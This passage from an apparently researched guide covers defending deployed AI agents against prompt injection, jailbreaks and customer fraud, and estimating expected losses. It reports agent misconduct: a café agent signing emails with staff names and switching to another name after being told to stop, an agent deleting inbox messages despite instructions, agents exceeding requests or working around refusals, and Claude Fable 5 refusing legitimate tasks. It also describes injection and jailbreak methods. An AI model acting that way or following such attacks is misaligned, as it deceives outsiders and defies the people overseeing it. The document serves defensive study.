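Using only the first stage would stop about one more dangerous action a month but cause roughly 8,100 more mistaken blocks. If each mistake costs 50 cents of a clerk's time, each additional dangerous action stopped costs about $3,900. That expense makes no sense for a refund agent limited to $200 a day per customer, but it might for an agent that could delete the customer database.

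False positives also add up over a long task. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the mistakes are independent, a task with 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one interruption. The shop should therefore measure false positives per completed task as well as per action.

Anthropic's figures may not apply to a shop, because it measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Those actions came from sessions in which an employee had rejected an action or someone had flagged it later. The sample therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a classifier to detect.

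Auto mode did much worse in a stress test with Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 81% of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and wrongly blocked about 20% of 111 permitted ones. The testers deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% for ordinary work, but an attacker would look for such unclear cases.

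Before comparing two classifiers, the shop should set both to the same false positive rate on its own past conversations. Otherwise the one that blocks more of everything will look more robust. The shop should also check the false positive rate for customers whose ordinary requests resemble attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

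### Claude Fable 5 and the disputed jailbreak

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, relies heavily on classifiers. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a dangerous request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to the weaker Opus 4.8.

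Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a system to test it. They should allow benign work, such as debugging, and much of the low-risk group that falls between benign and high-risk. But Anthropic set them to block requests that don't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that under 5% of traffic fell back to the weaker model at launch.

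Soon after the launch, the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said he had bypassed the restrictions on topics including cybersecurity and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. It also argued that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the classifiers, which run separately. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, however, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

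A different jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on June 12. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the technique got no further than the safety margin.

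Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do something its classifiers were meant to block, so the safeguard failed. But if a jailbreak must produce help that no other public model would give, their report does not show one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this narrower definition, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence, and other researchers can repeat it. The company has since proposed a severity scale based on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to use and to find. Developers should decide how to define and rate jailbreaks before testing, so that the results don't influence those decisions.

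The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic trained it to stop the Amazon technique, so its near-perfect results against that technique are weak evidence of how well it will stop the next one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* concedes that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

By July 24, when the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Opus 5. In about 100 hours of attacks on Opus 5's similar safeguards, Trajectory Labs completed one harmful task, using a method that Anthropic does not expect to work widely. 10a Labs completed none in 16 hours, and Gray Swan's automated attacker also completed none, with 150 attempts per task.

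These cybersecurity tests provide little evidence about planted instructions. Gray Swan's improved attacker succeeded in most of its coding attempts against Opus 5, but no injection detectors were running, so a buyer still needs to know how well the detectors work against it.

### Would classifiers have saved the Project Vend shop?

Anthropic added no jailbreak classifiers to the Project Vend shop, but they would probably have missed most of the tricks that worked. The table shows what each safeguard could have done, based on what it reads.

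| What happened | Jailbreak classifier | Injection probe | Action classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff asked for discounts and free snacks | Nothing forbidden to detect | Nothing planted in fetched data | Could block sales below cost |
| A reporter had the agent play a Soviet vending machine | Might detect the manipulation, if trained on such cases | Nothing planted in fetched data | Could block a price of zero |
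| A reporter supplied forged board minutes | No forbidden content | Might flag the orders in them, if it reads uploaded files | Could block free goods, unless its rules let the board approve them |
| Impostors asked for MacBooks at $5 | Nothing forbidden to detect | Nothing planted in fetched data | Could block the price, but not recognise the impostor |

Anthropic's classifiers for weapons and cyberattacks would not have flagged a request for a free snack, because it contains no forbidden content. Anthropic also says that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud or ordinary social engineering. The shop could write its own constitution and train a classifier on it, but honest customers also ask for discounts, often in the same words, so a classifier strict enough to stop the cheats would also annoy honest customers by blocking their requests.

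The newsroom's agents suspected that the minutes were forged and accepted them anyway. A separate classifier could have blocked the minutes regardless of what the two agents decided, but it would have needed a way to tell forged minutes from real ones. A good forgery reads just like the original, so the only reliable check is against a record that the customer can't alter, such as a list of the actual directors.

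An action classifier had the best chance of catching these tricks, because they all led to an absurd price. But if its rules allow exceptions that management has approved, it has to determine whether the approval is real, just as the agent does. The stress test of auto mode suggests that classifiers do this badly. For a rule as simple as a minimum price, the shop would do better with a fixed limit in its software.

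A trial without classifiers can therefore predict the results of some attacks better than others. If customers talked the agent into giving away stock, adding a jailbreak classifier would probably change little, and the developer should expect similar losses after deployment. If the agent answered dangerous questions or obeyed text planted on a supplier's page, the finished product may do much better, as the browser results show. The trial also can't show how many honest customers the classifiers would turn away, or whether an attacker could deliberately trigger them to stop the shop from trading.

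Much of this is easy to check after the trial. The developer can run the saved conversations, fetched pages and actions through each safeguard and count how many attacks it would have stopped and how many honest sales it would have blocked. The attackers should then get another try, as they should after any other fix.

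## Limiting what a deceived agent can do

Classifiers and probes can stop an attack only if they recognise it, and a good forgery is hard to recognise. Other safeguards use ordinary software to block the harmful action, so they still work when the model has been deceived and nobody has noticed the attack. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) aim to ensure that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

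Writing a rule into an agent's instructions does not limit what the agent can do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. The limit has to be enforced between the model and its tools. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) applies the same principle to robots, so that accepting an instruction does not in itself authorise a robot to carry it out.

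### One forged letter, two designs

Suppose the clothes shop delivered a $900 coat 60 days ago. The customer uploads a forged letter in which the head of customer service grants a full refund to a new card. In the first design, the refund rules are in the model's instructions, and the refund tool pays any amount to any card. In the second, the tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and code checks the rest.

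| Step | The model decides | Code enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
| The letter arrives | The model may suspect a forgery and ask for confirmation | The same |
| The customer persists | The model may drop its objection, as the newsroom's agents did | The same |
| The agent requests the refund | Nothing else checks the delivery date | Code sees that the 30 days have passed, finds no exception in a record that only signed-in managers can change, and refuses |
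| The money moves | $900 goes to the new card | Nothing moves. Even with a manager's approval, the money could only go to the card that paid |

The model is just as easy to fool in the second design, but fooling it no longer gets the customer the refund. The customer would have to deceive a manager or steal a manager's login.

The second design does not stop fraud that stays within the rules. A customer who falsely reports that last week's $180 parcel never arrived will pass every check. The spending cap limits the loss. With ten accounts, a cap of $200 per customer per day and three days before anyone notices, the most a fraudster can take is $6,000. A cap of $1,000 a day for the whole shop would halve that, but five fraudulent refunds would then use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting.

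A limit also has to cover every way the same loss can happen. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that agents did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. Agents also often look for another way after a refusal. In Project Vend, refunds and store credit rose as discounts fell. The shop should therefore count refunds, credit, discount codes and free replacements against one cap.

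A spending cap limits an agent's payments but doesn't stop it from making promises. After a colleague reported shoplifting, Anthropic's shop agent tried to hire that colleague as a security officer and began negotiating an hourly wage, though it had no authority to employ anyone. Code can reduce the risk of such promises by filling in the prices and refund amounts in the agent's messages from the shop's records.

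To handle customer identity, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest either asking customers for their credentials when the agent tries to act, or blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session. The second option suits the clothes shop better, because the agent cannot reveal an address it has no access to, even if a planted delivery note deceives it.

Some violations only become visible across several steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. Sending that report to the auditor then looks fine because the tool and the recipient are both approved. The researchers built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It caught 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it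 could block actions, the share of harmful actions that one agent completed fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent so that outside text has little or no influence over which tools it uses. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they deliberately limit the tasks each design can handle.

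| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests the list does not cover | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Changing course after reading something | Alter the contents of those calls |
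| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, yes or no | Tasks that need several documents read together | Get one document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | Plans that depend on what the text says | Corrupt the text that passes through |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Tasks whose steps nobody can foresee | Corrupt the values the program uses |
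| Context minimisation | Software deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the customer's wording | Influence the first step |

For a furniture shop's customer-service agent, the researchers recommend the action selector and context minimisation, because the main threat is the customer. If a customer asks for a quote and slips in a demand for a huge discount, the model first turns the request into a database search. The software then deletes the message, so the model writes the quote without seeing the demand. However, the action selector relies on a fixed list, so it will wrongly turn away honest requests that the developers did not think of.

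CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements the code-then-execute pattern. One model reads only the user's request and writes a program. A second model, with no tools, processes any untrusted text. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks it against written policies before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that ordinary permissions are weaker because, if an agent may send email at all, a planted instruction can still make it send confidential data in a plausible message.

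Suppose a clerk asks the agent to refund an order if the courier has lost the parcel. The program fetches the delivery note, has the second model judge whether the parcel is lost, and pays the refund if it is. A planted instruction to pay someone else can't add a step to the program, but a note that falsely reports the loss will still trigger the refund. In tests with false data instead of instructions, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) found that a plan-then-execute design lowered attack success only from 49.1% to 40.7%, while CaMeL's strict mode lowered it to zero.

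CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that someone has written the policies correctly, as *SoK* (2026) points out. If a dishonest customer types a lie into the chat, the lie goes straight to the model that writes the program. CaMeL therefore protects the clothes shop much better against planted delivery notes than against dishonest customers. For those customers, the shop needs fixed refund rules.

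### What these designs cost in tests

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on CaMeL. It tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised its planted text over six rounds, with feedback only on whether each version had worked. The table gives results for three models on 57 benign tasks and 389 attack cases. Progent, another design-based defence, uses the user's request to generate rules about which tools the agent may call and with what inputs.

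| Model | Measure | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Honest tasks completed | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| | Attacks that succeeded | 8.7% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Honest tasks completed | 89.5% | 78.9% | 38.6% |
| | Attacks that succeeded | 16.5% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Honest tasks completed | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| | Attacks that succeeded | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

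CaMeL's protection is strong, but its value depends on the model. With Haiku 4.5, it stopped about five more attacks out of 389 but prevented the model from completing 17 of the 40 honest tasks it could otherwise complete. That trade-off is worthwhile only if a single successful attack would be disastrous. Progent appears to lose far fewer honest tasks here, but it did badly on a second, more open-ended set of tasks, where GPT-4o-mini completed 35% of shopping tasks without Progent and none with it.

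Tasks are hardest to protect when the user lets outside text choose the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Undefended agents were most vulnerable on these tasks. Progent and a similar defence often allowed the agent only to read during them, which blocks the attack but also prevents the agent from doing the job.

CaMeL may reduce task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on industrial tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. One of CaMeL's designers worked on this study.

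Agents that operate a computer through the screen lose more performance, because they normally look at each screen before deciding what to do next. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), whose team included two of CaMeL's designers, adapted CaMeL for these agents in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They report that the protected agents kept up to 57% of frontier models' performance. For that result, the agent had five tries at each of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence. It completed only 28% on the first try.

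### When a second check adds little

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first check lets 100 through. If the second fails independently, it stops 90 of those, and 1% of all attacks succeed. If it has exactly the same blind spot, it stops none and 10% succeed. For two checks with the same miss rate p,

share missed by both = p² + r·p(1 − p),

where r is the correlation between their failures. With p at 10% and r at 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get past both, more than five times as many as with two independent checks.

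A supervising agent that runs on the same model as the agent it supervises, like Project Vend's CEO agent, is likely to have a high r. Suppose a supervisor catches 900 of 1,000 attacks in a test but misses 70 of the 100 that fool the shop agent. It then stops only 30% of the attacks that the shop agent fails to resist. A developer should therefore test a supervisor on attacks that have already fooled the agent.

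Using different models does not guarantee that two checks are independent. Foerster and colleagues had GPT-5 check the screen and Claude Haiku 4.5 check the web page's code, but a manipulated advertisement designed to make everything look legitimate still got past both. Measuring r on a fixed set of attacks is difficult in general because an attacker who knows about both checks will look for cases that both miss.

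Checking incoming data and outgoing actions separately helps more, because each check covers different information. A probe on the incoming data might miss a cleverly worded instruction in a delivery note, but an action classifier could still block the resulting payment to a stranger. Both checks miss a false report of a lost parcel. Looking up the parcel in the courier's own tracking system would catch the lie, unless the attacker can alter that record too.

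A team of agents can be unsafe even when each agent is protected. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that applying CaMeL to each agent in a team cut the success rate of planted-text attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent copied untrusted text into its message to another, which treated the message as a trusted instruction. Passing such text through a separate data channel brought the rate to zero in 949 cases per model. However, the trials used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

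### What human approval adds

People approve many bad requests when asked to sign off on an agent's consequential steps, even though their approval seems like the most independent check available. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to make 960 decisions about an agent's proposed actions, half of which were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
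|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Giving approvers better information more than halved unsafe approvals but doubled the time per decision. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Approvers at a real shop would probably do worse, because forbidden requests are rare there.

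The facts on the approval screen should come from the shop's records, because an approver who reads only the agent's account of a refund will share the agent's mistakes. Dziemian and colleagues note that full action logs are too long for people to inspect effectively. The software should also ask for approval again if the amount or the card changes afterward.

Frequent approval requests wear people down. Of the 290 reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had turned on automatic approval. Without it, users could face hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of growing trust, so developers shouldn't treat them as a reason to loosen an agent's limits.

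Setting rules in advance reduces the number of prompts, but only rules that forbid an action reliably prevent it. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who were asked about every action, but the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. The groups' set-ups differed in several ways, so the rules may not explain the whole gap.

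The shop should require human approval only for refunds that are large or hard to reverse. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) similarly ranks agents by whether the harm they could do is recoverable. If the shop makes 300 refunds a day and each approval takes 33 seconds, approving all of them takes two and three-quarter hours. Approving only the 15 above $200 takes about eight minutes. For longer jobs, a person can approve the whole plan once, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes. Holding smaller refunds for a day would also give staff time to cancel bad ones, but it would slow service for everyone.

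### Running honest customers through the same limits

A limit that refuses everything would stop every attack, so the shop also has to measure how its limits affect honest customers. It can run the same jobs from honest customers with the limits off and on, using the same model and the same number of tries. For each job, it should record whether the agent finished alone, finished after an approval or failed, and how long the customer waited.

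The jobs should include honest customers who fare badly under strict rules. One may have cancelled the card they used to buy the coat, and another may want to return a gift. A theatre company that received ten torn costumes will exceed $200 at once.

Suppose the agent finishes 950 of 1,000 honest jobs alone without limits. With limits, it finishes 880 alone and 50 after an approval, so 20 more jobs fail. If a failed job costs the shop $30 and an approval costs $1, the limits cost $650, or 65 cents per job. The shop can then loosen one limit at a time to see which adds the most cost, and rerun the attacks after each change.

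The shop should also note why each job failed, because the model may refuse some jobs for reasons unrelated to the limits. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 legitimate tasks that contained no attack, possibly because the tasks came from a benchmark built around such attacks. The researchers therefore reported the model's results both with and without the refusals.

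Approvers need testing under normal working conditions as well. The shop can plant a few forbidden requests among the real approvals its staff handle over full shifts, then compare the share they catch in the first hour with the share they catch in the last.

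## Deciding on release: from test results to expected harm

After measuring how often attacks succeed with every safeguard and limit in place, the clothes shop still has to decide whether that rate is low enough. A success rate of 0.2% could mean one bad refund in ten years or several a day, depending on how many attacks the agent faces. The harm done by each successful attack matters just as much.

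### From a test rate to a yearly loss

For planted instructions, the calculation is

expected loss per day = exposures per day × share carrying an attack × share of attacks that succeed × average loss per success.

An exposure is one piece of outside text that the agent reads. Suppose a browser agent reads a million web pages a day across all its users, one page in 100,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of hostile pages succeed. The agent reads ten hostile pages a day, and an attack succeeds about once every 50 days, or about seven times a year. If each success costs $500, the yearly loss is about $3,650.

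Now suppose thieves learn that attacking the agent is profitable. Hostile pages become ten times as common, and better attacks raise the success rate to 2%. Although the agent hasn't changed, it now meets 100 hostile pages a day and two of them succeed, which costs $365,000 a year.

The developer can count exposures in its own logs and limit the loss from each successful attack with spending caps. Tests give a rough estimate of the success rate. The share of pages that carry an attack is the least known input, because attackers decide it and can change it within a week. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) cites the security company Check Point, whose detections of indirect prompt injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. If the same share of pages carried an attack, the example agent would be successfully attacked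 about 20 times a day, even with a 0.2% success rate.

The 1% figure is a weak basis for a forecast. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would produce the same figure with no attacks, and prompts seen by a security company may not resemble ordinary web pages. The fivefold rise is harder to dismiss, unless the detector also changed. A developer should run the calculation with several attack rates, from one in 100,000 to one in 100, and find the rate at which the loss becomes unacceptable.

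The inputs also affect each other. When an attack works, other people copy it, so a higher success rate leads to more attacks. Losses therefore tend to come in bursts. An average of seven thefts a year could mean none for two years, then 21 in one afternoon of the third, after someone plants a working attack on a popular page.

For dishonest customers, it makes more sense to count people than messages, because each person can keep trying. Suppose the clothes shop has 100,000 customers a year, one in 10,000 is a serious fraudster, and each fraudster has a 20% chance of finding a method that works within 50 conversations. Two will succeed each year. If each takes $2,000 a day for three days before anyone notices, the shop loses $12,000. Noticing after one day would cut the loss to $4,000, even with no improvement in the agent.

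The shop can compare the pessimistic estimate with what the agent saves and with what human clerks already lose to the same tricks. If the estimate is too high, the shop should work on whichever input costs least to reduce, which will often be the loss per successful attack. The shop should not rely on an average if a single successful attack could ruin the business, as it might if the agent can delete the customer database. In that case the shop should remove that permission.

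### Do test rates overstate or understate the risk?

Test attackers have advantages that real ones lack. In the 2026 competition, participants knew which action to trigger and lost nothing when an attempt failed. OpenAI gives even more help to the automated attacker it uses to test ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. According to *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), this attacker can try each idea in a simulator and read the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides from the public. A thief planting text on a web page would have to guess most of this information.

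On the other hand, the competition lasted only three weeks, while real attackers can number in the thousands and work for years. It also left out attackers who build up a false story over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues warn that even low attack success rates matter when an agent processes thousands of outside inputs a day.

Real attackers can also choose the weakest deployment. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking on, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. VentureBeat points out that the lower figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and that customers who build on the model through the API don't get those safeguards. With ten hostile pages a day, about 18 attacks a year would succeed against the protected product and about 1,150 against the unprotected one. An attacker who plants text on a public page doesn't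 need to know which agents are unprotected, because the page will reach them all.

Both sides are partly right because they are considering different inputs. For attackers of a given skill, a test probably overstates how often a single attempt succeeds. But it gives no upper limit on the number of attempts or on how much attacks will improve by next year. A cautious developer can use the measured rate for the first weeks after release and ten times that rate for the first year. The factor of ten is a rule of thumb, but the record of Anthropic's browser extension suggests it isn't excessive.

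### Claude for Chrome, from preview to general release

Anthropic released Claude for Chrome, which it now calls Claude in Chrome, in stages over about a year. At each stage except the third, it published results from its own attack tests.

| Stage | Who could use it | Test | Attacks that succeeded with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research preview, August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | 123 cases | 11.2% |
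| Beta, November 24, 2025 | All Max subscribers | An adaptive attacker with 100 tries per environment | About 1% |
| Wider beta, December 18, 2025 | All paid plans | No new figure | |
| General release, 2026 | All paid plans, with no need to approve every action | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | None against Claude Opus 5, 0.3% against Claude Fable 5 |

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) also reports preview-stage results for a small set of attacks specific to browsers, such as those using form fields that an agent can see but people can't. New safeguards cut the success rate on that set from 35.7% to zero. But the set covered only four types of attack, and Anthropic had designed the safeguards with such attacks in mind, so the headline rate of 11.2% was a better guide to how often a new attack might succeed.

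The company also limited what a successful attack could reach. It blocked the extension from financial services sites and some other risky categories, let users withdraw access to any site, and had the agent ask before making purchases, publishing content or sharing personal data.

By November the attack success rate had fallen to about 1%. Anthropic then widened access, although its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* acknowledges that this rate "still represents meaningful risk".

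*Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's announcement of the general release, reports that newer models resisted every attack in the original test, even without the probes and classifiers. Anthropic therefore retired that test and built a harder one. In the harder test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7% of the time with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 and 17.6% of the time without them.

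A set-up much like the one that scored about 1% in November therefore did more than ten times worse against the attacks of 2026. The tests also differed in other ways. Anthropic had extended thinking off in the first and on in the second, and it changed the grading method. Still, a loss calculation that used 1% in November would have been far too optimistic if attacks of this quality had reached the web that winter.

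The same caution applies to the current zeros. Anthropic checked the successful attacks on Fable 5 by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

These rates count only attacks that the model saw. Sometimes an agent never opens the page with the planted text, and Opus 4.5 saw fewer attacks than the other models for reasons like this. The loss calculation must also count only the attacks that agents see, or it will overstate the expected loss.

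General release also let the agent act by default without human approval for each step, while a classifier compares its actions with the user's request. Users can switch approvals back on, and companies can restrict the extension to approved sites. Adding users and removing approvals at the same time makes it harder to tell which change caused any rise in successful attacks, so a smaller developer would do better to make one change at a time.

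Anthropic did not specify a success rate that would trigger the next stage. Its announcements also omit the number of hostile pages users encountered during the previews. That number would be valuable to other developers because it is the input they know least about.

### Staged release as a continuing test

A preview can measure some things well, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often attacks succeed when hostile pages are rare. Suppose 1,000 users each have the agent read 50 pages a day for three months. That makes 4.5 million pages, of which 45 are hostile if the share is one in 100,000. If 0.2% of attacks succeed, the developer should expect to see no successful attacks. If 2% succeed, there is still about a 40% chance of seeing none. Three months without a successful attack therefore wouldn't show whether the success rate was 0.2% or ten times higher.

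The same preview could estimate the share of hostile pages to within about a third if people check the pages the detectors flag and read a sample of the rest. To measure how often attacks succeed, the developer has to supply the attacks, either by offering a bounty or by planting harmless test instructions on pages that consenting users visit.

Atlas is an example of testing that continues after release. When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of successful attack, the company trains the agent against it and improves the surrounding safeguards. It also feeds techniques it sees outsiders using into this process. In December 2025, the process led to a new version of the agent for all Atlas users. In one attack the automated attacker had found, a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.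 The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or external reports.

For the clothes shop, a plan might look like this.

| Stage | Refunds without approval | Move on when | Pull back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 invited customers | Up to $50, held for a day | Hired specialists find no new method in their last week | Any refund goes to a card that did not pay |
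| One customer in ten | Up to $100, held for a day | Staff notice nine out of ten planted frauds within a day | Two frauds use the same method |
| Everyone | Up to $200 a day per customer | | Fraud costs more than $1,000 in a week, or goes unnoticed for three days |

The shop should write these conditions down before the first stage, because once the agent is saving money, a manager will be tempted to dismiss two suspicious refunds as bad luck. The plan should name the person who can pull the agent back without asking anyone else, and say what that involves. Usually it is enough to require a signature on every refund while the agent keeps answering questions. The shop should practise the switch on a working day to check that enough clerks are on duty to run the fallback.

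A quiet period is evidence for widening the limits only if attackers had a reason to try. A $50 refund held for a day attracts few professional attackers, so raising the limit to $200 can attract some the shop has never faced. The specialists should therefore attack the agent under the next stage's limits before those limits apply to customers.

### Andon Labs' shop and café

The successors to Project Vend have been open to the public since April 2026, and most of their reported failures are the agents' own mistakes. Luna, the agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, started with $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports muddled staff schedules and large unnecessary orders within two weeks, and Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that the surplus included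 candles. In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*).

At the café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, hires staff, deals with suppliers and orders stock, while baristas make the coffee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* lists five missed deadlines with the main wholesaler, ten orders to one supplier within 48 hours, and 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. An Andon Labs employee told Brooks (*The barista is human*, 2026) that Mona probably forgets past orders once they drop out of its context window.

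The most serious failure cost the café no money and involved no attack. Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it signed with another employee's name. The software could have prevented this by filling in the sender's name automatically.

The café's accounts also leave out the time that Mona's mistakes took from other people. Mona had never seen the street but sent the police a sketch of the outdoor seating, which they returned for revision. It often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that these people never agreed to take part, and argues that a human should review any outgoing action that affects outsiders. A release calculation should include outsiders'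 time in the loss per failure.

Published accounts describe few attacks on the two businesses. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* reports that one visitor to the San Francisco shop tried to bargain over a $75 hoodie and learn the shop's margins. He told a reporter that he "was trying to gaslight it", but he got neither a discount nor the figures. The shop's agent did better than the newsroom's, though he made only one visit.

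Low traffic makes the absence of successful attacks even less informative. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported in November that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. Ten purchases a day for seven months is about 2,100. If one customer in 10,000 is a serious attacker, the chance that the café has served even one is about 19%. The San Francisco shop was no busier when an SFGATE reporter visited in September, judging by the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026): "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast".

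The two businesses are therefore better evidence about capability than about robustness. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs had already found that its agents handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and judgment. Co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg that simpler operations still go better and that the vending machines remain among the company's best.

### Attacks on released products

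Much of the public evidence on released agents consists of demonstrations. In April 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs showed that a malicious add-on could make an agent send a user's WhatsApp history to a stranger without the user approving the malicious tool. Fortune (2025) reported that users posted working prompt injections against OpenAI's Atlas soon after its release in October 2025. OpenAI pointed to its systems for quickly blocking attack campaigns and to a mode in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

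In July 2026, Manifold Security found a way to attack Claude for Chrome without planting text. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that any other extension in the same browser could fake a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks, some of which read the user's email, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who let the agent act without asking. A prompt injection test would not have found it, because the agent was carrying out what looked like its user's request. The loss calculation therefore needs a separate line for ordinary software flaws like this one.

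Criminals have moved beyond demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Such tools let people with little skill use an expert's methods, which could raise both the share of hostile pages and the attacks' success rate.

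Confirmed losses are much harder to find. The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classifies the weakness in Atlas as a hazard rather than an incident, because nobody had reported specific harm. Real attacks may still have been rare, but victims may also not know they were attacked. If an attack leaves no trace in the agent's reply, a user who later finds money missing may blame a stolen password.

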